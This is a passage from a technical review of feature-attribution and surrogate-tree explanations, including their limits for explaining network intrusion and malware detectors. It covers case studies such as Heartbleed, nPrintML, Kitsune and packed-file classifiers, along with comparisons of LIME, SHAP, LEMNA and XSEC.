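Günther and colleagues summarise *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) as showing that attributions often fail to test properties of a model in general settings. Two one-feature models show how this can happen. Let f(x) = x³ − x − x² and g(x) = −x³ + x − x², and let the background data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both models output 0 at x = 0 and have a mean output of −1, so the Shapley value of x there is +1 for both. But a small increase in x from 0 lowers the output of f and raises the output of g.

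Any rule that uses only the prediction and the Shapley value to guess the effect of a small increase gives the same answer for both models. If the models are equally likely, the rule is right half the time. This is true even without sampling noise or correlated features.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) likewise find that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably identify locally important features, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent. Suppose a model outputs A when a switch is 1 and B when it is 0. The switch, A and B are all 1 in the input and 0 in the background. The Shapley values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for the switch. Yet changing B alone would not affect this prediction, because the switch is 1. B gets credit because the calculation also runs the model with the switch at 0.

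### The cost of provable explanations

An alternative is to look for a sufficient reason, which is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. For example, if "port below 1024 and no flags set" guarantees the label "attack", those features are a sufficient reason for it. But Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) recount in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, and harder still for a neural network.

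Finding a small sufficient reason remains hard even when some exceptions are allowed. A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to preserve the prediction with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-hard for decision trees. For neural networks the problem is hard for NP^PP, a harder class that combines searching with counting.

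The problem is difficult partly because fixing another feature can make the prediction less certain. Suppose two features each take the values 0 to 9 with equal probability, and a model outputs 1 unless exactly one of them is 0. The table shows the probability that the output stays 1 when different sets of features are fixed at their values in the input (0, 0). The last column shows the probability of preserving the output, averaged over all inputs, which Bassan and colleagues use to define a global reason.

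| Features fixed | Probability of the same output at (0, 0) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82% | 70% |
| Either one | 10% | 82% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Suppose δ is 80%, and a program starts with both features fixed and tries to drop one at a time. At (0, 0) it can't drop either, because dropping one alone lowers the probability to 10%, although dropping both would meet the requirement. The global average, by contrast, never falls when the program fixes another feature, because it equals 1 minus the average Gini impurity after dividing the inputs by the fixed features, and a finer division can't raise that impurity. If the program can't drop a feature now, it can't drop it later either, so one pass through the features is enough to find a set from which no more features can be removed.

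Bassan and colleagues use this property to prove that, for a fixed dataset, a program can find such a global reason in polynomial time for any model it can query. The local version of the problem remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. They also show that a program can find a global reason within a constant factor of the smallest size, while no comparable guarantee is possible for local reasons.

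Explaining the whole model is easier than explaining one prediction, but the global guarantee covers only the average over the dataset. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) warns that with many features, a dataset covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, so an explanation fitted to it may miss the model's true logic. For example, a feature with a different value in every record, such as an exact duration, would be a perfect global reason even for a detector that ignores it.

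Surrogate trees are one way to avoid the hardest local cases. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* describes a result for inputs drawn uniformly at random. If a small tree agrees with the model on enough of these inputs, the features on an input's path through the tree are, with high probability, a short probabilistic reason for its label. This result again depends on the tree's fidelity to the model on a stated set of inputs, and the inputs a model receives in practice are far from uniform.

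### Are trained networks simpler than the worst case?

The auditing lower bound relies on models that assign labels at random to many small strips of each region, and one can reasonably object that training would never produce such models. NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and a solver may handle many real models quickly. But the need for other inputs in each region doesn't depend on how strange the model is.

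The objection is weaker against the theorems on informativeness, which hold for every function in the class, including simple ones. Even if the model is a straight line, its gradient is uninformative to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable, because informativeness depends on what the recipient can justifiably assume. In the 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a bank may be unlikely to use a very irregular model, but reply that the applicant can't assume this.

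A developer can know more, and can make a network more regular. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, and findings that gradients are often noisy in ordinary image networks but frequently readable in networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs. This is encouraging evidence that a network can be both regular and accurate, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks are regular enough. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's tests on tabular data, linear LIME often fitted deeper networks poorly. Those networks may have been smoother at smaller scales, but they were not close to linear across the neighbourhoods that LIME used.

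### The authors' view of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. In 2025, Günther and colleagues found it "hard to imagine" that current local methods could be appropriate under the Act without additional information about the model or the explanation's stability. They left open whether richer explanations could meet the need or whether developers should abandon these methods. By 2026 they were more optimistic, arguing that explanation cards might offer a practical way to meet some of the Act's requirements.

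These are the researchers' own interpretations, and they acknowledge that the meaning of such legislation is still debated. The theorems can't settle that debate, because a court could consider an explanation meaningful if it helps someone contest a decision, even if it reveals little about the model's other outputs.

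## What surrogate trees found in intrusion and malware detectors

Researchers have fitted surrogate trees to several published security detectors and found that many seem to rely on artifacts of how the data was recorded. The trees were useful mainly for forming hypotheses, which researchers then had to test by running the detector on new or altered inputs. Choosing those inputs well required considerable knowledge of network protocols.

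### Why security data differ from deployed traffic

Public security datasets are scarce. According to Jacobs and colleagues, companies rarely share traffic records because they can expose what users do and how a provider runs its network. Most public datasets come from simulations or small testbeds, or have lost much of their value through anonymisation. Labelling is also harder than for photographs, which crowd workers can label, because a network flow usually needs an expert. One of the most widely used datasets, CIC-IDS-2017, covers five days in July 2017 on a small network built to resemble a company's. It contains benign traffic and 13 attacks, some with only a handful of examples.

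Traffic also changes over time. In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest to recognise six types of service, such as chat and video streaming, in VPN traffic. Its F1 score was 88.0 out of 100 on flows from the same period as its training data, but 11.0 on flows recorded later.

Attackers choose their own inputs, which is a problem most other fields don't have. A testbed recording shows an attack made with one tool and one set of options. If a detector has learned to recognise those options, an attacker can often escape it by changing them, even without knowing how the detector works.

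These problems lead to common mistakes in research. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don’ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, identified ten pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from leading security venues. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists all ten, including sampling bias, spurious correlations, lab-only evaluation and unrealistic assumptions about attackers.

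Another of the ten is ignoring base rates. Suppose one flow in 2,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but flags 1% of benign flows. In a million flows, it raises 495 correct alarms and 9,995 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are real. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, 99% of its alarms would be real.

### Heartbleed: a sensible tree for a detector that failed

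Heartbleed is a flaw in the encryption software of some servers. An attacker sends a short "heartbeat" message with a length field that overstates its size. A vulnerable server replies with a message of the stated length, which exposes data from its memory.

Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017 and reproduced the excellent results others had reported. The forest's F1 for Heartbleed was 1.000, but the test data contained only three Heartbleed flows. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, detecting all three can't rule out a miss rate of 63%, even for attacks recorded in the same way.

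The pruned tree that TRUSTEE extracted from the forest separated all the Heartbleed flows with a single test of whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes. The test is plausible because Heartbleed produces oversized replies. But when Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature from the dataset, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. In the original packet recordings, they found that the attack tool had never closed its connections between heartbeat messages, which made both values high.

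The researchers then generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The packets were as large as before, but the connections were much shorter. The forest missed all 1,000 attacks, and its F1 for Heartbleed fell to 0.000. An attacker would lose nothing by closing the connection early, since the data would already have leaked.

The replies in the new attacks were about as large as the old ones, so the tree's first test would presumably still label these flows as Heartbleed. The forest gave none of them that label, so the tree's fidelity to the forest on the new attacks must have been close to zero. An analyst who looked only at the tree might have concluded that the forest had learned how Heartbleed works.

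The experiment shows that a large reply was not enough for the forest to recognise the attack. But the forest may not have relied on timing alone. Closing a connection early also changes other features, such as the flow's duration, and any of them could have contributed to the failure.

### nPrintML: the time-to-live field

nPrintML gives a model the raw bits of packet headers instead of features designed by experts. Each bit is 1 or 0, or −1 if the packet lacks that part of the header. The first five packets of a flow provide 896 features each, for a total of 4,480, and software then selects and tunes a model automatically.

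Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the published detector, which had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. They extracted a tree with a fidelity of 0.999, whose first splits used bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field, a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets don't circulate forever.

The testbed's layout explains why TTL was so informative. The benign traffic came from machines inside the recorded network, and the attacks from machines outside it. Most attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, which starts the counter at 64, while the flooding attacks came from one running Windows 8.1, which starts it at 128. Such differences are easy to learn from raw bits. In binary, 64 is 01000000 and 63 is 00111111, so passing through one router changes seven of the eight bits.

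Removing the TTL bits didn't solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues kept removing the most prominent features and retraining the model until only the bits of the TCP options field remained, and F1 was still 0.990. Each round of retraining produces a new model, so this result is stronger evidence about the dataset than about the original detector. With 4,480 features and so little variety in the recordings, almost any part of the header could separate the classes.

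To test the original detector elsewhere, they recorded about 12 hours of traffic on a university campus and labelled it using alerts from Suricata, a separate intrusion detection system.

| Campus traffic | Flows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (no Suricata alert) | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |

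The average F1 was 0.282, slightly below the 0.33 expected from random guessing among the three labels. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain why the detector recognised none of the denial-of-service flows, although Suricata's labels are imperfect and some flows without an alert may have been attacks.

The tree helped to explain why the detector found so few port scans. In a port scan, an attacker probes many ports to see which are open. Most scans in the nPrint training data consisted of a single packet, so all the features for the second packet were −1, and the tree used one of these features to identify scans. Most scans on the campus network had a second packet, so the detector missed them. Attackers send this packet to reset the connection, which avoids triggering one of the target's defences.

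### Kitsune: packet volume

Kitsune learns only from normal traffic. It uses several autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to reproduce their own inputs, and its anomaly score is the size of the reproduction error. The inputs are 115 statistics about recent packets, 23 for each of five time windows from 100 milliseconds to one minute.

Kitsune's developers tested it on Mirai, malware that infects cameras and other connected devices. Their traffic recording has about 120,000 benign packets over 70 minutes, followed by about 640,000 packets over 50 minutes of attack. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a tree from Kitsune and pruned it to three branches. The only features left were packet counts over the past minute and the past 1.5 seconds.

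A device infected with Mirai looks for other devices to infect, contacts the attacker's control server and floods a target with traffic. The recording combines the search with a flood of address requests, at about six times the benign packet rate. Arp and colleagues had already found that a simple boxplot, which flags unusually high values, did nearly as well as Kitsune on this recording. They considered such a large difference in volume unlikely on real networks.

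Jacobs and colleagues then altered the recording by spreading out the infected devices' address requests so that the packet rate stayed below set limits, such as 10 to 50 packets per second. They left the order of the packets unchanged. As the rate fell, Kitsune's scores fell into the range for benign traffic, which confirmed that volume mattered, as the tree had indicated. The test was imperfect because the change also raised the scores of some benign packets, probably because all 115 statistics depend on the packet counts. Jacobs and colleagues add that Kitsune may still detect other attacks well if trained on representative data.

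### Four detectors and two explanation methods

In *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) applied TRUSTEE to Kitsune and three newer detectors, HorusEye, ENIDrift and HELAD. All four use autoencoders, in different arrangements. The table gives fidelity as R², which is negative when a tree does worse than predicting a constant. The last column gives the results after researchers slowed the Mirai attack as before. The Kitsune result in that column comes from Jacobs and colleagues.

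| Detector | Mirai: full tree, pruned tree | CIC-IDS-2017: full tree, pruned tree | Scores when the attack was slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786, 0.721 | 0.843, 0.919 | Fell sharply |
| HorusEye | −1.365, 0.000 | −0.956, −0.018 | Fell, but less |
| ENIDrift | 0.715, 0.000 | 0.929, 0.530 | No clear pattern |
| HELAD | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | Barely changed |

The full surrogate tree for Kitsune had a fidelity of 0.99 in the earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues and 0.786 in Kumar and Thing's, although both used the same Mirai recording. Jacobs and colleagues fitted their tree to a subset of 300,000 packets, half benign and half anomalous, while Kumar and Thing sampled from the whole recording. The different mix of packets may explain much of the gap.

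Some of the other figures probably reflect technical problems. ENIDrift's full tree for Mirai had only three leaves, so keeping its ten largest branches should have changed nothing, yet the pruned tree had a single leaf. HELAD's fidelity was exactly zero in all four tests, although its full trees had about 20,000 to 26,000 nodes. Kumar and Thing had to modify the detectors' code to work with TRUSTEE, so the figures may reflect flaws in that integration as well as the detectors' complexity.

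A surrogate tree with low fidelity can mislead an analyst, as HELAD's shows. Slowing the Mirai attack hardly changed HELAD's scores, even though the top feature in its tree for that attack was a packet count. Kitsune's tree had the same top feature, so an analyst might have suspected that HELAD shared Kitsune's weakness.

Kumar and Thing also compared the trees with SHAP. They selected the records that followed one path through a tree, ran KernelSHAP on a sample of them, and measured what share of the features on the path were also among SHAP's leading features. The average share over three paths was 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift. The three scores they give for Kitsune, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, average 0.367, so one of the reported figures must be wrong. HELAD was too slow and used too much memory for SHAP.

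They conclude that SHAP and the surrogate tree conflict for Kitsune and ENIDrift but agree for HorusEye. The agreement for HorusEye means little, because the tree predicted that detector's scores worse than a constant would. The conflict for Kitsune may be smaller than it looks. Kitsune's features include many versions of the same packet count, over different time windows and groupings of addresses. SHAP's top three features were all packet counts, and the tree's top three included a different packet count. Counting only exact matches treats this as disagreement, although both explanations attribute the scores partly to traffic volume.

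### Malware classifiers and packed files

A static malware classifier examines a program file without running it. Many malware authors "pack" their files, meaning they compress or encrypt the contents, but ordinary software companies also do this to protect their code. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise packing instead of malicious behaviour.

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) tested this by varying the training data. They trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on six mixes of about 8,800 Windows files. Half the files in every mix were packed malware, and the benign half ranged from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. They trained five models on each mix, extracted a tree from each model with TRUSTEE, and examined the bytes behind the leading features by hand.

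When all the benign files were unpacked, the leading feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV". It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in about 340 to 370 of the 4,396 malicious ones. The four bytes that spell "QQSV" are actually machine instructions that Microsoft's compiler often produces, and packing hides them. A rule that labels files containing "QQSV" benign and all others malicious would be right for about 80% of the files in this mix, without any information about what the programs do.

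When some of the benign files were also packed, the leading features were mostly byte sequences from digital certificates, which software companies use to sign their files. In one run with 40% of the benign files packed, the leading sequence appeared in 63% of benign files and 4% of malware. Certificate bytes were also the leading features when every file was packed, so removing the difference in packing didn't make the classifiers rely more on program behaviour.

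Signed software may well be safer on average, so a certificate is more relevant than a recording error. But a byte sequence doesn't prove that a signature is valid, and a malware author could append the same bytes to a file without changing what it does.

Mohammed and Zhang conclude that 85–90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. This figure depends partly on how they classified the features. For example, they counted the "QQSV" instructions as a trace of the compiler but counted other short instruction sequences as behaviour.

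Mohammed and Zhang found similar features with XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees. However, the feature names and scores they report for XGBoost on the first mix are identical to TabNet's in all five runs. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the comparison is convincing only for the other mixes. On EMBER, a separate malware dataset, two of the three trees each used a single feature, and the two features were different. Mohammed and Zhang take this as evidence that the classifier relies on one feature at a time, but they report no fidelity scores to help rule out poor or unstable surrogates, which could produce the same result.

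They also didn't test the classifiers on altered files, for example by adding certificate bytes to malware or removing them from benign files and recording how often the label changed. The study gives good evidence that the datasets contain shortcuts. It is plausible that the classifiers depend on them, but this is unconfirmed without such a test.

### Removing suspect features and testing again

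ShortcutCatcher, the program that Zhao and colleagues developed, includes this kind of test in training. It uses feature importance scores instead of a surrogate tree, and it needs a second labelled dataset from different conditions, called the verification set. The program repeats these steps:

1. It trains the model and finds the five features with the highest importance scores.
2. It removes each of the five in turn, retrains the model and measures its accuracy on the verification set.
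3. It permanently removes the feature whose absence gave the best result.

At the end, it keeps the version that did best on the verification set. Zhao and colleagues then measured that version's performance on a third dataset, the check set, which was not used in the selection.

Zhao and colleagues tested the program on four traffic classification tasks, none of which involved detecting attacks. In one scenario, the verification and check sets were later recordings. In another, they also replaced the IP addresses and shifted the TCP timestamps in those recordings to imitate a different network. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for a random forest whose own training and test data were already in time order.

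| Task | Test flows or packets from the training dataset | Later traffic: before, after removal | Later traffic with altered headers: before, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services over a VPN | 53.9 | 22.7, 40.1 | 11.4, 36.4 |
| Android apps, recorded later | 66.5 | 54.7, 58.9 | 17.3, 26.5 |
| Android apps, other versions | 70.5 | 58.7, 58.9 | 16.6, 28.5 |
| Websites | 61.4 | 59.4, 59.4 | 9.5, 20.5 |

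The gains were large with altered headers but small on unaltered later traffic, except for the VPN task, where removal raised the score from 11.0 to 43.7 with a random split of the training data. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the altered data make the test somewhat circular. They changed the addresses and timestamps because they suspected those features, and the program then found that the model did better without them. The check set had the same alterations, so it can't show whether the gains would carry over to a network that differs in other ways.

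The alterations did reveal one unexpected problem. After changing the addresses, Zhao and colleagues had to recalculate each packet's checksum, a number that receivers use to detect transmission errors. The program then began removing checksum features from the app models. The computers used for the original recordings had left the checksum calculation to their network hardware, so every packet in a flow had the same recorded value, which identified the flow. Because the researchers who made the datasets had recorded one app after another, these values also revealed the app.

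The program removes one feature at a time, so it can miss shortcuts that depend on several features together. If two features always match, removing either one may change nothing because the model can use the other. The program also didn't help every model. For a small neural network on the VPN task, F1 went from 21.2 to 21.1. Even the models it helped still scored poorly, and Zhao and colleagues argue that these low scores reflect the difficulty of the tasks more realistically.

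### Exposing a dependence and clearing a model

Jacobs and colleagues point out that one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't show that it can be. Proving that a model can be trusted would mean accounting for every input it might receive, and they describe doing this for an arbitrary model as an unsolved problem.

A surrogate tree that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model is sound, partly because the tree can use a sensible feature while the model depends on something else, as happened with Heartbleed. Pruning can also remove the suspicious branch, and the dataset may lack the inputs that would expose the problem. Even when the tree does show a shortcut, an analyst may not recognise it. For example, a test of byte 49 in the VPN traffic means nothing to someone who doesn't know what that byte contains.

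A suspicious tree doesn't prove that the model is flawed. Jacobs and colleagues note that a very small tree may mean that the model has learned a shortcut, or that the task is too easy to need machine learning. The HELAD tree suggested a weakness that didn't appear when Kumar and Thing tested for it. The VPN tree was also misleading about which bytes the network needed.

The tests that settled these questions required knowledge of how the protocols work. To produce realistic Heartbleed attacks, Jacobs and colleagues needed to know that an attacker could close the connection and still obtain the data. They slowed the Mirai attack by delaying the requests, but left the reply timestamps unchanged to preserve the measured round-trip times. Changing the 78 flow features arbitrarily could have produced a flow that no computer would send, and a mistake on such a flow would be little evidence of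 how safe the detector is in use.

ShortcutCatcher automates the search for features to remove, but someone still has to supply a verification set that differs from the training data in the right ways. If every available recording came from computers with the same checksum setting, for example, there would be no evidence for rejecting the checksums.

These studies don't show how common such failures are. Jacobs and colleagues examined seven published models and reported a possible problem in each, but described three of them only as "potential" or "likely". They chose models whose code and data were public, and cautioned that the results are "in no way representative" of machine learning in network security.

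## Trusting explanations of individual security alerts

Surrogate trees describe a detector as a whole, but analysts usually handle one alert at a time. Local explanations seem well suited to this work because they score the features behind a single output. Analysts can rely on those scores more for some decisions than for others.

### From the detector to the analyst

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues worked with the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia for their 2025 paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*. The university runs Suricata, which raises an alert when traffic matches a hand-written signature. Software groups similar alerts, and people label each group "important" or "irrelevant". The irrelevant groups include false alarms and routine scans for old vulnerabilities. Kalakoti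 and colleagues trained a neural network on 20,000 groups to predict these labels, then explained its predictions with LIME, SHAP and two methods that use the network's internals.

An analyst who decides to investigate an alert can use the explanation to choose where to look. If the packet count has the highest score, the analyst opens the recording and looks at the packets, which wastes a few minutes if the explanation is wrong.

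Dismissing an alert is riskier, because nobody will look at the traffic again. Suppose the explanation attributes an alert to a large transfer, and the analyst recognises it as the nightly backup. Dismissal is safe only if nothing else about the flow is suspicious, and the analyst can't establish that from a list of scores.

A blocking rule needs even more evidence, because it applies to future traffic on which the explanation method never queried the model. From high scores for the port and the packet count, the analyst can't determine where to set the threshold or how much benign traffic the rule would block. A rule that matches one benign flow in 1,000 would block 10,000 of every 10 million benign flows.

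The Tallinn analysts named five features they consider important, including how often a signature matches per day and how similar an alert group is to others. Kalakoti and colleagues report that the explanations agreed strongly with this list. This is weak evidence that the explanations describe the network, because a program that ignored the network and always printed the same five features would agree perfectly. If the network had learned a shortcut, an accurate explanation of it would match the list poorly.

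One of the five features is the output of another program, which marks each alert group as typical or unusual. If an explanation gives this feature a high score, the analyst still has to find out why that program marked the group as unusual.

### LEMNA and xNIDS

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed a local method for security models and tested it on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions start in compiled programs. LEMNA makes altered copies of an input by setting randomly chosen features to zero, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the outputs, much as LIME does. But it fits several linear models at once. This is a mixture regression, which treats each output as lying near one of K linear models:

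$$y\approx\beta_k\cdot x+\text{noise, with probability }\pi_k,\qquad \sum_j\big|\beta_{k,j+1}-\beta_{k,j}\big|\le S.$$

The explanation uses the coefficients of the linear model that best fits the detector near the original input. A constraint called the fused lasso limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ. It suits sequences such as the bytes of a program, where neighbours often work together.

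Suppose a detector outputs 1 if exactly one of two flags is set and 0 otherwise, and an analyst wants to explain its output of 0 for a flow with both set. Altered copies of the flow cover all four combinations of the flags. One linear model fitted to them with equal weights gives both flags a coefficient of zero, as if neither mattered. A mixture of two linear models can match all four outputs exactly. The first, x₁ + x₂, is wrong only when both flags are set, and the second, 2 − x₁ − x₂, is wrong only when neither is. The second applies to this flow, and its coefficients of −1 correctly indicate that clearing either flag would raise the output.

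However, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ also cover all four outputs, and each gives one flag a coefficient of +1, which is misleading here. A small S rules out this pair, because its neighbouring coefficients differ by 2. In a table of unrelated features, neighbours need not have similar coefficients, so S has to be large and the program could return either pair.

xNIDS, which Feng Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023, is specific to network intrusion detectors and is meant to help operators write defence rules. Many of these detectors remember earlier traffic. Kitsune, for example, scores each packet using statistics about the previous minute, so altering only the current packet can miss the cause of an alert. xNIDS therefore samples around the earlier inputs as well as the current one, and it takes account of dependencies between features when it fits its explanation. This widens the query set in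 a sensible direction, but a rule based on the result still needs testing on benign traffic.

### An early comparison on four security tasks

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) made the first broad comparison of such methods in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They rebuilt four published systems. Drebin+ and Damd detect Android malware, Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in source code.

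They proposed six criteria. Descriptive accuracy measures how quickly the detector's score falls as the analyst removes the highest-ranked features. Sparsity measures how few features receive substantial scores. Completeness requires a usable explanation for every input, and stability requires similar results from repeated runs. Efficiency means the method doesn't delay the analyst's work, and robustness means an attacker can't disconnect the explanation from the prediction.

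The table gives the area under the curve for descriptive accuracy, where lower is better. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and raw gradients all need the network's weights. LRP passes the output backwards through the layers, dividing it among the units in each.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | Damd | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 |
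| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Raw gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 |

Warnecke and colleagues found that LEMNA did worse than LIME on all four tasks, although Guo and colleagues had reported that LEMNA had much higher fidelity than existing methods. The two studies used different tests and mostly different models. Warnecke and colleagues also wrote their own version of LEMNA, which used three linear models and 500 altered copies of the input per explanation. The conflict at least shows that a method's ranking can depend heavily on who runs the comparison and how.

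Some failures were easy to see. SHAP gave every feature of one benign Android app a score of zero, because none of its random changes to the app made the detector classify it as malware. For a malicious app, LRP marked 14 program instructions as relevant, while LEMNA marked 2,048. LEMNA also took about an hour to explain the largest app.

One of their examples shows why an expert can't judge an explanation by whether it looks right. A program copied 100 characters into a space for 50. LIME highlighted the copying command, where the error occurs, while integrated gradients highlighted an earlier command that filled the source with characters. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation. But the detector, VulDeePecker, may have flagged the program because of the earlier command, in which case integrated gradients explains its decision better.

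### Repeatability and running time

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, measured the stability and speed of explanation methods on five security datasets. They were promoting a rival method, XSEC, a neural network that produces its own explanations. To measure stability, they ran each method with two random seeds and calculated the share of the ten highest-ranked features that appeared in both lists. The times are for explaining the test set on a laptop, one input at a time. For comparison, the table includes the share expected from two randomly chosen lists.

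| Dataset | Features | Two random lists | LIME: overlap, time | SHAP: overlap, time | LEMNA: overlap, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 135 | 0.07 | 0.116, 194 s | 0.170, 402 s | 0.381, 2,297 s |
| Phishing websites | 38 | 0.26 | 0.559, 18 s | 0.771, 43 s | 0.704, 517 s |
| Network intrusion | 39 | 0.26 | 0.419, 40 s | 0.532, 294 s | 0.740, 1,061 s |
| Windows malware | 100 | 0.10 | 0.192, 357 s | 0.229, 1,872 s | not applicable |

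On a fifth dataset, of network attacks, the overlap was 0.560 for LIME and 0.586 for SHAP. LEMNA handles only two classes, so it has no results for the last two datasets. xNIDS took about 7,200 seconds on the 4,000 test flows in the network intrusion data, or about 1.8 seconds per flow, compared with about 0.07 for SHAP and 0.01 for LIME. Shreekumar and colleagues state that xNIDS's results also varied between runs, but their text doesn't give a number.

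The overlap for PDF malware is very low, perhaps partly because a top-ten list must have ten entries even if fewer features matter. If two runs agreed on one feature and filled the other nine places at random, their overlap would be 0.16, close to SHAP's 0.170. The entries an analyst sees after the first one or two may therefore be noise.

XSEC has an overlap of 1 on every dataset because it does no random sampling after training. Training produces ten typical patterns for each class and a fixed set of masks, each of which selects a few features. To explain a prediction, XSEC finds the patterns of the predicted class that the input matches best and adds up their masks, weighted by how close each match is. It took 4.6 seconds to explain the network intrusion test set.

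A repeatable explanation can still be wrong. A program that always listed the first ten features in alphabetical order would also have an overlap of 1. Raw gradients had an overlap of 1 too, although Shreekumar and colleagues found them less faithful than XSEC. The test kept the trained model fixed, so it doesn't show whether retraining XSEC would change its masks.

In Shreekumar and colleagues' case study of network intrusion data, most benign flows have a minimum time-to-live (TTL) of 31, while malicious flows often have higher values. XSEC ranked this feature in its top three for one flow of each kind. For a separately trained neural network, LIME ranked it 10th and 31st, and SHAP ranked it 8th and 10th. Shreekumar and colleagues count the higher rank in XSEC's favour, but the two neural networks may rely on different features. TTL depends on how a computer network is laid out, so it may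 well be a shortcut, as it was for nPrintML. In that case, XSEC's explanation is useful mainly as a warning about the detector and isn't good evidence that the flow is malicious.

### Queries that no network or file could produce

A flow record has to obey the rules of network protocols and arithmetic, but the altered copies used in many explanations don't. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) groups these rules into four types.

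| Type of rule | Example | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed values | A duration can't be negative | Random noise takes a short duration below zero |
| Order | The largest packet is at least as big as the mean, and the mean at least as big as the smallest | Setting only the largest packet to zero |
| Protocol | Only TCP flows have TCP flags | Changing the protocol from TCP to UDP but keeping the flags |
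| Derived values | The range is the largest value minus the smallest | Changing the largest value but not the range |

Such violations can be very common. Suppose a method keeps or zeroes the largest, mean and smallest packet size independently, each with probability 1/2. If the original values are positive and all different, half of the copies have an impossible order. If a record has six such sets of values, for packet sizes and gaps in different directions, only one copy in 64 would have all six sets in a possible order.

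Program files have similar constraints. If half the bytes in a file are zeros, the entropy of its bytes (a measure of how random they look) can't exceed 5 bits per byte. Combining that file's byte counts with an entropy of 7.5 from another file describes a file that can't exist. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove that interventional SHAP samples from a different distribution than real files whenever groups of features depend on each other. They found clear correlations between byte counts, entropy and text strings in two public datasets of Windows programs, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS. This is good evidence that SHAP queries the model with unrealistic files, but it doesn't show how much those queries change the attributions.

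El-Mahmoud and colleagues apply the earlier point about models that agree on the query set to inputs that obey the rules. If two detectors give the same outputs on all valid inputs, a method that uses only those outputs must give both the same explanation. A method that also queries impossible inputs can give them different explanations, even though the detectors give the same outputs on all real traffic.

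Even occasional violations weaken this guarantee. If each of 500 copies independently has a 99% chance of being valid, the probability that all are valid is only 0.7%. One invalid copy in 500 may barely change a fitted line, but the theorem no longer rules out a difference.

To test the effect in practice, El-Mahmoud and colleagues built a version of LIME that makes each copy in four steps. It draws a protocol from the training data, draws the categorical features from records with that protocol, adds noise to the numeric features, and repairs any remaining violations. They compared it with standard LIME on four datasets and three types of model. The table gives the overlap between the top features in repeated runs, averaged over the three models. Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either.

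| Dataset | Standard LIME | LIME with repaired copies |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The paper emphasises the last two datasets, where standard LIME was perfectly repeatable in all six cases and the repaired version averaged 0.575. This shows that repeatability depends on the query set. But the repaired version was more repeatable on the other two datasets, so repairing the copies doesn't always uncover hidden instability. The repair also changed both the sampling and the validity of the copies, so it is impossible to tell which change was responsible.

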